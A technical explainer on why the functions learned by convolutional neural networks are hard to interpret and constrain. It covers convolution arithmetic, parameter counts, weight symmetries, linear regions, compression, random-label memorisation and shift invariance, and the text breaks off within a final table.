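# Why the function learned by a convolutional neural network is hard to interpret and constrain

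## What a convolutional network is, and what interpreting or constraining it means

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns a grid of numbers, usually the pixels of an image, into an answer such as a label. It slides small grids of weights across the image, then across the results, layer after layer. People write the program, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them until the network's answers on a collection of labelled images come close to the labels. The trained network may sort photographs into a thousand categories, but the people who built it can rarely say what in an image determines the answer, or guarantee how the network will treat an image unlike those in the collection.

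The design comes from the study of animal vision. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) starts the history of CNNs with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar of light at one place and one angle, and other cells that still respond when the bar shifts slightly. Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds of cell into a layered computer model, the Neocognitron, in 1980. A small CNN classified handwritten digits in 1989. CNNs became popular in 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier methods on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories.

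CNNs now share computer vision with transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch interact with every other. Transformers often serve as the image encoders of language models that accept pictures, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026). Image generators have also moved from a convolutional design, the U-Net, to transformers, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). The difference in accuracy can be small. *ViT-5* (2026), which proposes a new transformer, reports 86.0% on ImageNet, against 85.5% for the best CNN-based models in its comparison. CNNs are still widely used where memory and power are scarce. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) describes lightweight CNNs as dominant on low-power microcontrollers, which have difficulty running transformers because a transformer's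 resource use grows with the square of the number of patches. CNNs also remain common in medicine. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* counts CNNs in 115 of 127 studies and transformers in 25, mostly from 2024 onwards, and *MedNeXt-v2* (2025) describes convolutional U-Nets as central to outlining structures in three-dimensional scans.

### From pixels to class scores

Convolution is a weighted sum that the network repeats at every position. Take a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels and a kernel, which is a small grid of weights, of 3 by 3:

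```
image            kernel

1  0  2  3       -1  0  1
0  1  3  2       -1  0  1
1  0  2  3       -1  0  1
4  1  0  1
```

The layer first places the kernel over the top-left 3 by 3 patch, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, and adds the nine products. The right-hand column contributes 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, the left-hand column subtracts 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the middle column contributes 0, so the sum is 5. The layer then adds a constant called the bias, here −1, which gives an output of 4. The same arithmetic gives 6 one pixel to the right, and −1 and 3 at the two lower positions. These four outputs form a 2 by 2 grid called the feature map. This kernel produces large values where brightness rises from left to right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge.

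Two simpler operations usually follow. The ReLU activation replaces every negative number with zero, so the −1 becomes 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest number in each small block. Here the block holds 4, 6, 0 and 3, so the result is 6. Pooling shrinks the grid and discards some information about position, since the result would be the same wherever the 6 was in the block.

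A colour image consists of three grids, one each for red, green and blue, and these are its channels. A kernel for such an image has a 3 by 3 slice for every input channel, which makes 27 weights, and it adds all 27 products and the bias into a single number. A layer holds many kernels, often 64 or more, and each one yields an output channel of its own. In symbols, output channel k at position (i, j) is

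y_k(i, j) = ReLU( b_k + Σ_c Σ_u Σ_v w_k(c, u, v) · x_c(i + u, j + v) ),

where x is the layer's input, c runs over the input channels, and u and v run over the rows and columns of the kernel. One such channel is a unit, and a feature is a property of the input to which a unit responds. The kernels of the second layer read the channels of the first, so a unit there can respond to a combination of edges over a wider patch. In trained networks, as Lindsay notes, first-layer kernels resemble small oriented stripes, while later units respond to parts of objects and eventually to whole faces.

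The last layers are usually fully connected, so every output depends on every input. The final layer has one unit for each category, and the outputs of these units are the class scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### Training, parameters and hyperparameters

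The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they normally start as random numbers. Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct category. In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the first category is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The computer works out, for every parameter at once, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Then it moves each one slightly the other way:

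w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. With a slope of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight falls by 0.005. Each step uses only a small batch of images, and the procedure runs through the whole collection many times.

People choose the learning rate's starting value, the size of the kernels and the number of layers before training. These are hyperparameters, and no step of this kind changes them. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete set of hyperparameters in *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*. They trained 64 networks on computer-rendered forest scenes to mark the pixels that belong to trees and to estimate the trees' distance. They changed only the encoder, the large first part that processes the image, and kept the decoders, which turn the encoder's output into the two answers, the same.

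| Group | Typical hyperparameters | Values in Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | kernel size, number of layers, channels per layer, pooling | 64 different encoders; segmentation decoder with 128, 96, 64 and 48 channels |
| Optimiser | update rule, learning rate, batch size, passes through the data | AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each parameter; 0.0003 with a warm-up and gradual decline; 12 image pairs; 100 passes |
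| Regularisation | weight decay (a pull on weights towards zero), dropout (switching off random units during training) | weight decay of 0.01, not applied to biases |
| Data handling | image size, random crops and flips, division of the data | 512 by 288 pixels; 40 scenes for training, 5 for validation, 5 for testing |

The 40 training scenes, with 48 viewpoints each, give 1,920 image pairs. Each pass through them takes 160 batches, and training takes 16,000 steps in all. The settings fit in a short table, but the encoder of the top-ranked network, a CNN, has 28.8 million parameters.

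### The designer chooses only the inputs to training

The whole process has two steps:

θ = T(D, h, s), and then output = f_θ(x).

In the first step, training T turns the data D, the hyperparameters h and the seed s into the parameters θ. The seed is the number that initializes the random generators, such as those that draw the initial weights and shuffle the images. T, D and h make up the training configuration, and one execution of it is a training run. In the second step, the parameters define the learned function f_θ, which maps images to outputs. Different parameters can define the same function. For example, swapping two channels in a layer, along with the weights applied to them in the next layer, leaves every output unchanged.

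A designer picks D, h and s, and the rest follows from running T. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. In the forest experiment, 25 of the 64 networks ended up labelling almost everything as tree. Trees fill 75 to 91% of every frame, so this useless answer still scored about 0.93 out of 1 on the overlap between predicted and true tree areas. The failure was visible only in the scores for the background and for the outlines. Lin and colleagues wanted the silhouettes of branches, and nothing in their training code specified an all-tree answer, but their loss and settings produced silhouettes with some encoders and the all-tree answer with others. The test was harsh, with 40 training scenes and no prior training on other images,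 and several of the networks that failed were transformers, which need a lot of data.

The data supply most of what a convolutional network learns, but choosing the data gives little control over the result. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept the first point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* and point out that a person who had every image and label read aloud to them would still not grasp the whole. Someone can easily choose a million photographs without knowing which regularities in them a training run will pick up.

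### Full access without understanding

A trained CNN is hard to interpret even with full access to its internals. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, record every activation for any image, and change an activation and rerun the rest of the computation. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the brain, whose internal states are far harder to reach. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines, yet after training nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. Some commercial models are also called black boxes because their owners keep the weights private. Publishing the weights would give outsiders access, but the networks would remain just as hard to interpret.

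The form of a CNN is the short program, which is the same before training, when the answers are arbitrary, as it is afterwards. Whatever makes the network good at its task lies in its millions of parameter values. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) treat a machine-learned model as a fixed function with fitted parameters, which differs from Newton's law of gravity chiefly in size. They also locate interpretability mainly in the function's form rather than its particular values, since Newton's law is equally easy to follow whatever the gravitational constant is. That seems right for a law with one constant, but for a CNN it leaves out most of what people want to know.

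### Three aims of interpretation

Researchers have used "interpretability" for rather different kinds of work. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers claimed the property without defining it, and separated understanding how a model works from explaining its outputs without describing the mechanism. For CNNs, it helps to distinguish three aims.

One goal of interpretation is to predict how a network will behave on new inputs. We can run the network on any image we already have, but it is harder to predict its behaviour on images we don't have yet, such as those from a new camera or a different hospital. People usually rely on accuracy on a test set, which works as long as the new images resemble the test images. Lipton retells a case, not involving a CNN, where that condition fails. A model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who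 also had asthma. This was correct in the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away. Testing the model on data from the same records would not have revealed the problem.

Another aim is to explain a single decision, such as why the network labeled a scan "malignant". A common explanation is an attribution map, an image that rates each pixel by its importance to the decision. Such a map may show a doctor that the network's output depended on a mark in the margin and hardly at all on the lesion. It does not show how the network computed the output from those pixels, as Barez and colleagues stress, and it may not apply to another scan.

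The most demanding aim is to explain the internal computation by saying what the units detect and how later layers combine their outputs into class scores. Lipton's strictest standard is that a person should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. A single layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a grid of 56 by 56 needs about 116 million multiplications for one image, and a person doing one per second would take more than three and a half years. His milder standard requires only that each part have an intuitive meaning. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that success would mean having a language in which a programmer could write a capable network directly, without training. Tic-tac-toe meets that test because three rules are enough for unbeatable play. In 2019 they knew of no such language for image recognition. Lipton also points out that a linear model with enough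 inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can give identical answers but compute them differently, one using features that stay reliable in other settings and the other using a shortcut that does not. Conversely, the full list of weights describes the computation exactly, but nobody can predict much by reading it.

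### What it means to constrain a network

To constrain a network is to ensure that its learned function has a stated property. A typical one is that no change of at most ε to each pixel alters the label:

f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) for every x in a given set and every x′ whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x,

where f_θ here stands for the label with the highest score. The difficulty sits in the word "every". A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. If each may stay as it is or move one brightness level up or down, a single image has 3^784 variants, or about 10^374, and no test can run through them. Nor is the worry idle. Lipton cites the discovery that CNNs misclassify images after changes too slight for a person to see, even though the same networks do well on ordinary test images.

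The architecture guarantees some properties, such as that a network ending in a softmax gives probabilities that add up to one, whatever its parameters θ. But in an ordinary CNN, stability under small changes to the pixels depends on θ. A designer can encourage stability through the data, the loss and the other settings, and must then check the learned function, either by testing samples or by verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in the set. The check is necessary because the loss is an average over the training images, while stability also concerns other images. Gambhir and colleagues draw a similar distinction for interpretability, between what a designer builds into a model and what an analyst works out afterwards.

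## What the number of parameters explains and what it does not

VGG-16, a CNN that the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford released in 2014, has about 138 million parameters. Its regular design makes it easy to count. It has thirteen convolutional layers, all with 3 by 3 kernels, and three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer that reads c_in channels and produces c_out channels has

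3 · 3 · c_in · c_out + c_out

parameters, because every pair of channels has nine weights and every output channel has one bias. The first layer turns 3 colour channels into 64, which takes 1,728 weights and 64 biases.

| Layer | Inputs → outputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 → 64 channels | 1,792 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 → 64 | 36,928 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 → 128 | 73,856 |
| Convolution 4 | 128 → 128 | 147,584 |
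| Convolution 5 | 128 → 256 | 295,168 |
| Convolutions 6 and 7 | 256 → 256 | 590,080 each |
| Convolution 8 | 256 → 512 | 1,180,160 |
| Convolutions 9 to 13 | 512 → 512 | 2,359,808 each |
| Fully connected 1 | 25,088 numbers → 4,096 units | 102,764,544 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 → 1,000 | 4,097,000 |
| Total | | 138,357,544 |

Almost three quarters of the parameters are in the first fully connected layer. The input image is 224 pixels wide and high, and five pooling steps halve each side until the grid is 7 by 7. With 512 channels, that gives 25,088 values, and each of the layer's 4,096 units has a separate weight for every value. The layer uses each weight once per image. A convolution from 512 channels to 512 channels on a 28 by 28 grid uses each of its weights 784 times. It therefore performs about 1.85 billion multiplications, 18 times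 as many as the fully connected layer, with a fortieth of the parameters. The total number of parameters measures how many numbers the file stores, but it is a poor guide to where the network does its computation.

### Many parameter settings, one function

Swapping two channels is not the only change to the parameters that leaves a network's function intact. Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output:

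f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(4 − x).

At x = 1 the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 3, so the output is 3 · 1 + 5 · 3 = 18. If we swap the two units, each along with its output weight, the file lists its numbers in another order but the sum stays the same for every x. We can also multiply the first unit's input weight and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10:

f(x) = 0.3 · ReLU(20x − 10) + 5 · ReLU(4 − x).

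At x = 1 the first unit now gives 10 and contributes 0.3 · 10 = 3, as before. Its contribution stays the same at every x and for any positive scaling factor a, because ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z). Infinitely many parameter settings therefore define this one function. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, give both manipulations as reasons why nobody can simply read a network's mapping off its parameters.

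The channels in a 512-channel layer can be ordered in 512!, or about 10^1166, ways, and VGG-16 has six such layers. Comparing two trained networks weight by weight therefore requires matching their units first. As the scaling example shows, an output weight of 3 and one of 0.3 can have the same effect, so the size of a weight alone is not enough to tell how much it matters.

Still, these symmetries explain little of the difficulty. Reordering only relabels the units, and rescaling accounts for one degree of freedom per unit. VGG-16 has 12,416 ReLU units, counting each convolutional channel as one, so fixing the scale of every unit would leave more than 99.99% of the parameters free.

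### A formula for every region

A network made of convolutions, ReLU and max-pooling has another exact description. As long as no ReLU switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the whole network amounts to one weighted sum plus a constant. The two-unit network has three such pieces:

- f(x) = 20 − 5x where x is below 0.5, because only the second unit is active
- f(x) = x + 17 between 0.5 and 4, where both are active
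- f(x) = 6x − 3 above 4, where only the first is active

These pieces are the network's linear regions. In an image classifier, each region is a many-sided cell in a space with one dimension for every input number. Max-pooling adds borders wherever a different number becomes the largest in its block. For an input x in region ω, the class scores are exactly A_ω x + b_ω, where A_ω is a table of coefficients and b_ω is a list of constants.

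SplineCam, a program by Humayun and colleagues, draws these regions without sampling or approximation, but only on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. It starts with a polygon in the slice. Each first-layer unit switches along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into cells. Inside one cell the first layer is linear, so each second-layer unit also switches along a straight line there and cuts the cell further. The program repeats this down to the last layer, where it also finds the exact border between two classes. It takes about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for a VGG16 with 138 million parameters.

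Humayun and colleagues sampled images on a small CNN's border between the digits 2 and 3. Some looked plainly like a 3, which suggests that the border is in the wrong place. They also trained two networks with the same number of parameters, one to represent a simple outline and the other a convoluted one. The network with the convoluted outline divided the plane into far more regions.

Even with a formula for every region, the function is still far from understood. In VGG-16, A_ω has a row for each of 1,000 categories and a column for each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image. A single region therefore has about 150 million coefficients, more than the whole network has parameters, and they apply only until the next unit switches. One row gives the exact response of a class score to a tiny change in each pixel. But which row applies depends on the state of every switch in the network,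 and the formula doesn't explain why an image of a cat sets the switches differently from an image of a dog. The slices are also limited, because each covers only two of the 150,528 dimensions.

### The argument that no short description exists

Describing a network by its symmetries and regions does not make the description shorter. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that a short description of object recognition may not exist. They observe that everything people have meaningfully understood so far has had a compact description. Their three rules for tic-tac-toe cover 255,168 possible games. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, and even a modest estimate of the plausible ones, with 800 moves and 100 options at each, gives 10^1600. Nobody knows a compact rule for judging a Go position. Lillicrap and Kording believe that the rules of good Go play are heavy-tailed, meaning that after any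 small number of them, the remaining rules still contain much of the information. That would explain why centuries of instructional books have not captured the game.

Recognising objects, in their view, resembles Go more than tic-tac-toe. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. No general principle implies such facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. The training code can be short because the network learns these facts from the data and stores them in its weights. If the world contains a great many such facts, every description of a working network must be long, in any language.

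Lillicrap and Kording conclude from research on compression that networks trained on ImageNet cannot readily be shrunk below about 100,000 free parameters. They add that people cannot understand even these compressed networks in any meaningful sense.

The argument depends on the number, and also on the link between a short description and an understandable one.

### How far trained networks compress

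One of the three papers behind the figure of 100,000 does not support it. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers training really needs to adjust. They froze the D initial parameters θ₀, drew d random directions in the space of all parameters, and let training choose only how far to move along each direction:

θ = θ₀ + P z,

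where the columns of P are the random directions and z holds the d trainable numbers. They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. For handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters needed only about 750 numbers. Across 20 such networks the parameter count varied by a factor of 24 but the required d by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra parameters mostly added redundancy. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues had no reliable estimate, except that d was over 500,000.

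*PRANC* (Nooralinejad, Abbasi and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method for compression. It built each network as a weighted sum of random networks, so a file needs to hold only the random seed, the coefficients, and a few thousand parameters that normalise the activations. The compressed sizes in the table exclude the normalisation parameters. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and LeNet, SqueezeNet and the two ResNets are CNNs.

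| Network and task | Ordinary parameters | Trainable numbers | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits (Li and colleagues) | 44,426 | 290 | 90% of ordinary training |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 (Li and colleagues) | 62,006 | 2,900 | just over 50% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (Nooralinejad and colleagues) | 269,722 | 10,000 | 81.5% instead of 88.9% |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet categories (Nooralinejad and colleagues) | 11,227,812 | 100,000 | 61.1% instead of 82.1% |
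| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet categories (Nooralinejad and colleagues) | 11,227,812 | 200,000 | 67.3% instead of 82.1% |
| SqueezeNet, all of ImageNet (Li and colleagues) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | 90% of ordinary training |

Harder tasks need more numbers, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect. Even with a tenth of the ImageNet categories, using only 100,000 coefficients lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points.

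Results in bytes look better at first. At four bytes each, 100,000 parameters take up 400 KB. Lillicrap and Kording mention one possible exception to their figure, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), but its compressed network took 358 KB, which is hardly smaller. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got down to 46.3 KB with MobileViT, which combines convolutions with transformer layers. They wanted a guarantee about new images, and the simplest guarantee of this type has the form

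error on new images ≤ error on training images + √( (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Here |H| is the number of networks that the compressed format can express, n is the number of training images, and the statement holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A file of 46.3 KB has about 370,000 bits, so ln |H| is about 257,000. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the square root is about 0.32. Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter formula, but it still guaranteed only an error below about 94%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. Most of that 94% must therefore be mistakes that the compressed network already makes on its training images, so the 46.3 KB network does not achieve good accuracy on ImageNet.

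The figure of 100,000 still describes reasonably well what compression achieves, but it is not a lower limit. Training along random directions is a crude way to compress a network. According to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, often reach a low loss with fewer effective parameters than this method requires. Lotfi and colleagues likewise doubt that their own compression is close to the theoretical limit. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) says it has long been established that a network's effective dimension is far below its parameter count, but that one common way of measuring this dimension, from the curvature of the loss, has a weak theoretical basis.

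Being short does not make a description understandable as reliably as the argument requires. When Nooralinejad and colleagues slightly changed the seed of a compressed CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 9.4%, about the level of guessing. The coefficients are useless without the exact seed, so the researchers also suggest using the method for encryption. The compressed files are much shorter than the original networks but, if anything, harder to read. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) illustrates the general point with two ways of shortening Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Kepler reduced them to three laws, which improved people's understanding, whereas rewriting them in shorthand would only have made the book thinner. Queloz and Beckmann regard compression as a by-product of understanding. People value brief principles partly because teachers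 have to convey them to students, and a network trained only for accuracy is under no such pressure.

A long description can also be understood in parts. An encyclopedia can't be compressed to a page, but anyone can read one of its articles. If the weights of a CNN hold thousands of separate facts about balloons, dogs and bicycles, the whole may be too long to grasp, but researchers may still be able to study many of the facts and how the network uses them. For instance, researchers have built working curve detectors by hand. Lillicrap and Kording write that it may eventually be possible to meaningfully understand an ImageNet network, and that if it is impossible, people should look for a proof. Their argument makes a short, complete account of the network unlikely, but it doesn't show that nothing inside can be explained.

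### Spare units in wide networks

Ordinary trained networks, which nobody has tried to compress, already contain units that they could do without. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a unit prunable if its removal barely changes the output, and redundant if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. The properties can come apart. In the two-unit example, we can replace the term 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) with

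103 · ReLU(2x − 1) − 100 · ReLU(2x − 1).

The function is the same, and each copy is redundant given the other. But deleting the second copy raises the output at x = 1 from 18 to 118, so that unit cannot be pruned.

Casper and colleagues trained several well-known CNNs on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 at different widths, in most cases from a quarter to four times the usual number of channels. To measure prunability, they deleted random units until 20% of the network's labels for test images changed. To measure redundancy, they counted how many independent patterns of activation accounted for 95% of the variation in a layer. In nearly every case, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units, or both, without reducing accuracy. The number of remaining units also grew, but more slowly. Much of the growth in a wide network's parameter count therefore adds little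 to the complexity of the function.

Casper and colleagues tested whether narrow networks, which have fewer units per layer, are easier to interpret than wide ones. They generated the image that most strongly activates each unit and measured how smooth it was. Narrow and wide networks differed in many layers, but neither was consistently smoother. This is evidence against narrow networks being easier to interpret, but it isn't conclusive because smoothness is only a rough proxy for interpretability.

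Pruning individual weights reduces the parameter count further. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that cut it by a factor of ten or more by removing small weights. Nooralinejad and colleagues point out that even 400-fold compression of a VGG network leaves more than 300,000 parameters, which is more than an entire ResNet-20 has. They also note that a pruned network must store the position of each remaining weight along with its value. Because of this redundancy, VGG-16's 138 million parameters are a bad estimate of how complicated its function is. But a pruned network still has far too many parameters to read, so on this point the evidence favours Lillicrap and Kording.

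### One network, true labels and random ones

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network's size does not determine the function it learns. They trained a small version of Inception, a CNN with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then trained the same architecture with the same hyperparameters on the same images with random labels. Without data augmentation or weight decay, both networks matched the labels they were given on 100% of the training images. On test images, the network trained on the true labels was right 85.75% of the time, while the one trained on random labels was right 9.78% of the time, no better than guessing among ten categories.

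The network also fitted the training set when pure noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any hyperparameters for random labels. They also proved that a ReLU network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n images with d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as their CNN had.

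The number of parameters explains how a network can memorise random labels, but not why a network of the same size trained on true labels does well on new images. Classical learning theory also has trouble explaining this. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory guarantees a small gap between training error and true error when the set of functions a network can express is simple enough, and that for neural networks its measure of simplicity depends on the number of weights. For example, VGG-16 at 32 bits per parameter takes about 4.4 billion bits, and with ImageNet's training images the square root in the formula for compressed networks comes to about 35. This guarantees only that the error is below 3,500%, which is true of any network because error cannot exceed 100%.

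Compressibility distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones. Li and colleagues found that a fully connected network needed about 750 trainable numbers to learn real handwritten digits, but 190,000 to memorise random labels for the same images, or 3.8 per label. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, they could no longer obtain a useful guarantee, because every compressed network that fitted the labels took up more space than the training data. The regularities in true labels allow a shorter solution, and training evidently finds something close to one. Why it does so is less clear. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that merely call the chosen network "simple", because the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole set of functions, not of a single network. The objection applies less to the compression guarantees,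 which are themselves theorems, but these guarantees are loose and apply to the compressed network rather than the original. Redundant units don't indicate good generalisation either, since Casper and colleagues found that their number also grew with width in networks trained on random labels.

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, so nobody will understand it by reading its weights one at a time, and it has ample capacity to memorise. The count does not establish that the learned function is equally complicated or that its parts cannot be explained. A network with few parameters can also be hard to interpret. Even in the 4,970-parameter CNNs that Karimi and colleagues studied, explanations of single decisions vary with the training settings. Two networks of similar size may not learn equally useful functions from the same data. Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 1,735,178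 parameters, slightly more than their CNN, on the true CIFAR-10 labels. It fitted every training image but classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly.

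## How the architecture limits and favours certain functions

The fully connected network did much worse on the CIFAR-10 test images than the CNN of similar size, although both fitted every training image. The main difference between them was the architecture. An architecture makes some functions impossible to represent, whatever its parameter values, and makes some of the remaining functions much easier to learn than others.

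Convolution limits the functions a network can compute and favours some of them over others. Each output value of a 3 by 3 layer cannot depend on two pixels that are far apart, and the layer cannot apply one set of weights to the left half of an image and another to the right. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs can compute everything the convolutional layer can, because most of its weights could be zero and the rest could repeat the same nine values at every position. The fully connected network's poor test accuracy suggests that ordinary training does not find such a solution. Researchers can work out on paper what an architecture excludes, but they usually have to train networks and measure them to find out what it favours.

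### How much of the image one unit can use

The receptive field of a unit is the set of input pixels that can affect its value at one position. It depends on the kernel width k of each layer and on the stride s, which is the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. After L layers the field is

r_L = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · (s_1 · s_2 · … · s_{l−1})

pixels wide, where l runs from 1 to L and the product is 1 for the first layer. Three 3 by 3 layers with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. With stride 2 in every layer they give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, because neighbouring inputs of the second layer lie two pixels apart in the image and those of the third lie four apart. Pooling over blocks of 2 by 2 counts as a layer with k = 2 and s = 2. In VGG-16, the formula gives 196 pixels for the last convolutional layer, in an image 224 pixels wide.

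Pixels outside the receptive field have no influence on the unit, but the formula does not tell us how much of the area inside it matters. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how accurate a network can be when its units cover only small patches. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, and replaced most of its 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels, which add nothing to the receptive field. The resulting network, BagNet, comes in versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. It scores every patch separately for each category and averages the scores:

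score of category c = (1/N) · Σ_p w_c · g(patch p),

where N is the number of patches, g turns a patch into 2,048 numbers and w_c holds the weights for the category. The average stays the same if the patch scores trade places, so BagNet cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts.

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet ranked the correct ImageNet category in its top five for 80.5% of the images, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it did so for 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image, so a network can come close to VGG-16's accuracy without using global shape. The patches also show what the scores depend on. For example, fingers in front of a greenish background were a strong sign of a tench, a large fish, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up.

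BagNet shows that small patches are enough for this accuracy, but other CNNs could reach their accuracy in another way. To test this, Brendel and Bethge masked parts of an image one at a time and then all together. In BagNet, the effect of masking well-separated parts together equals the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true in VGG-16 once the parts were more than 30 pixels apart, even though its units can combine pixels much further apart. Parts interacted more strongly in deeper, more accurate networks. VGG-16's architecture thus allows it to use global shape, but training on ImageNet led it to do so only to a small extent.

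### Stride, pooling and shifts of one pixel

If an image moves one pixel to the right, the output of a convolution with stride 1 also moves one pixel to the right. Ignoring the image borders, the average over the whole feature map stays the same. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows that a CNN built only from such layers and a final average gives the same output for any image and its shifted copy, whatever its weights. Most CNNs lose this property because they shrink their feature maps to save computation.

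Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example. Max-pooling takes the larger number of each pair, and the second row is the first row moved by one position:

```
0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1   →   0 1 0 1   average 0.5
0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0   →   1 1 1 1   average 1.0
```

The cause is aliasing. Sampling preserves a pattern only if there are at least two samples for every cycle of its finest detail. Coarser sampling turns fine detail into a false coarse pattern, as when car wheels seem to turn backwards in a film. To reduce aliasing, Zhang takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then discards every other value. The rows become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same average. In ResNet-50, the strongest blur raised the share of ImageNet images that received the same label at two different shifts by 2.1 percentage points,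 while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Accuracy also rose slightly with the blur.

Blurring only partly solves the problem, because a ReLU can create new fine detail. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single bright point becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and subsampling, depending on its position. Both rows add up to 8, but a ReLU with a bias of −5 then turns the first into all zeros and leaves one positive value in the second. Training sets the biases, so nobody can tell from the architecture alone whether a blurred network will be stable.

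Azulay and Weiss also shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel. Three networks from the PyTorch library, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, changed their label for 6 to 7% of ordinary crops. When the researchers shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the networks changed their label for 18 to 20% of them. Training on random crops had made the networks stable mainly for images that resembled the training photographs.

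Newer CNNs are more stable. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) included ConvNeXt, a CNN design from 2022, in a similar test on 1,000 images. They moved the crop by one pixel within a larger photograph, which is like turning the camera very slightly. They checked the label and also the internal representation, which they used to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same category.

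| Network | Accuracy | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same similar picture, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 83.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| AFC (built to avoid aliasing) | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% |

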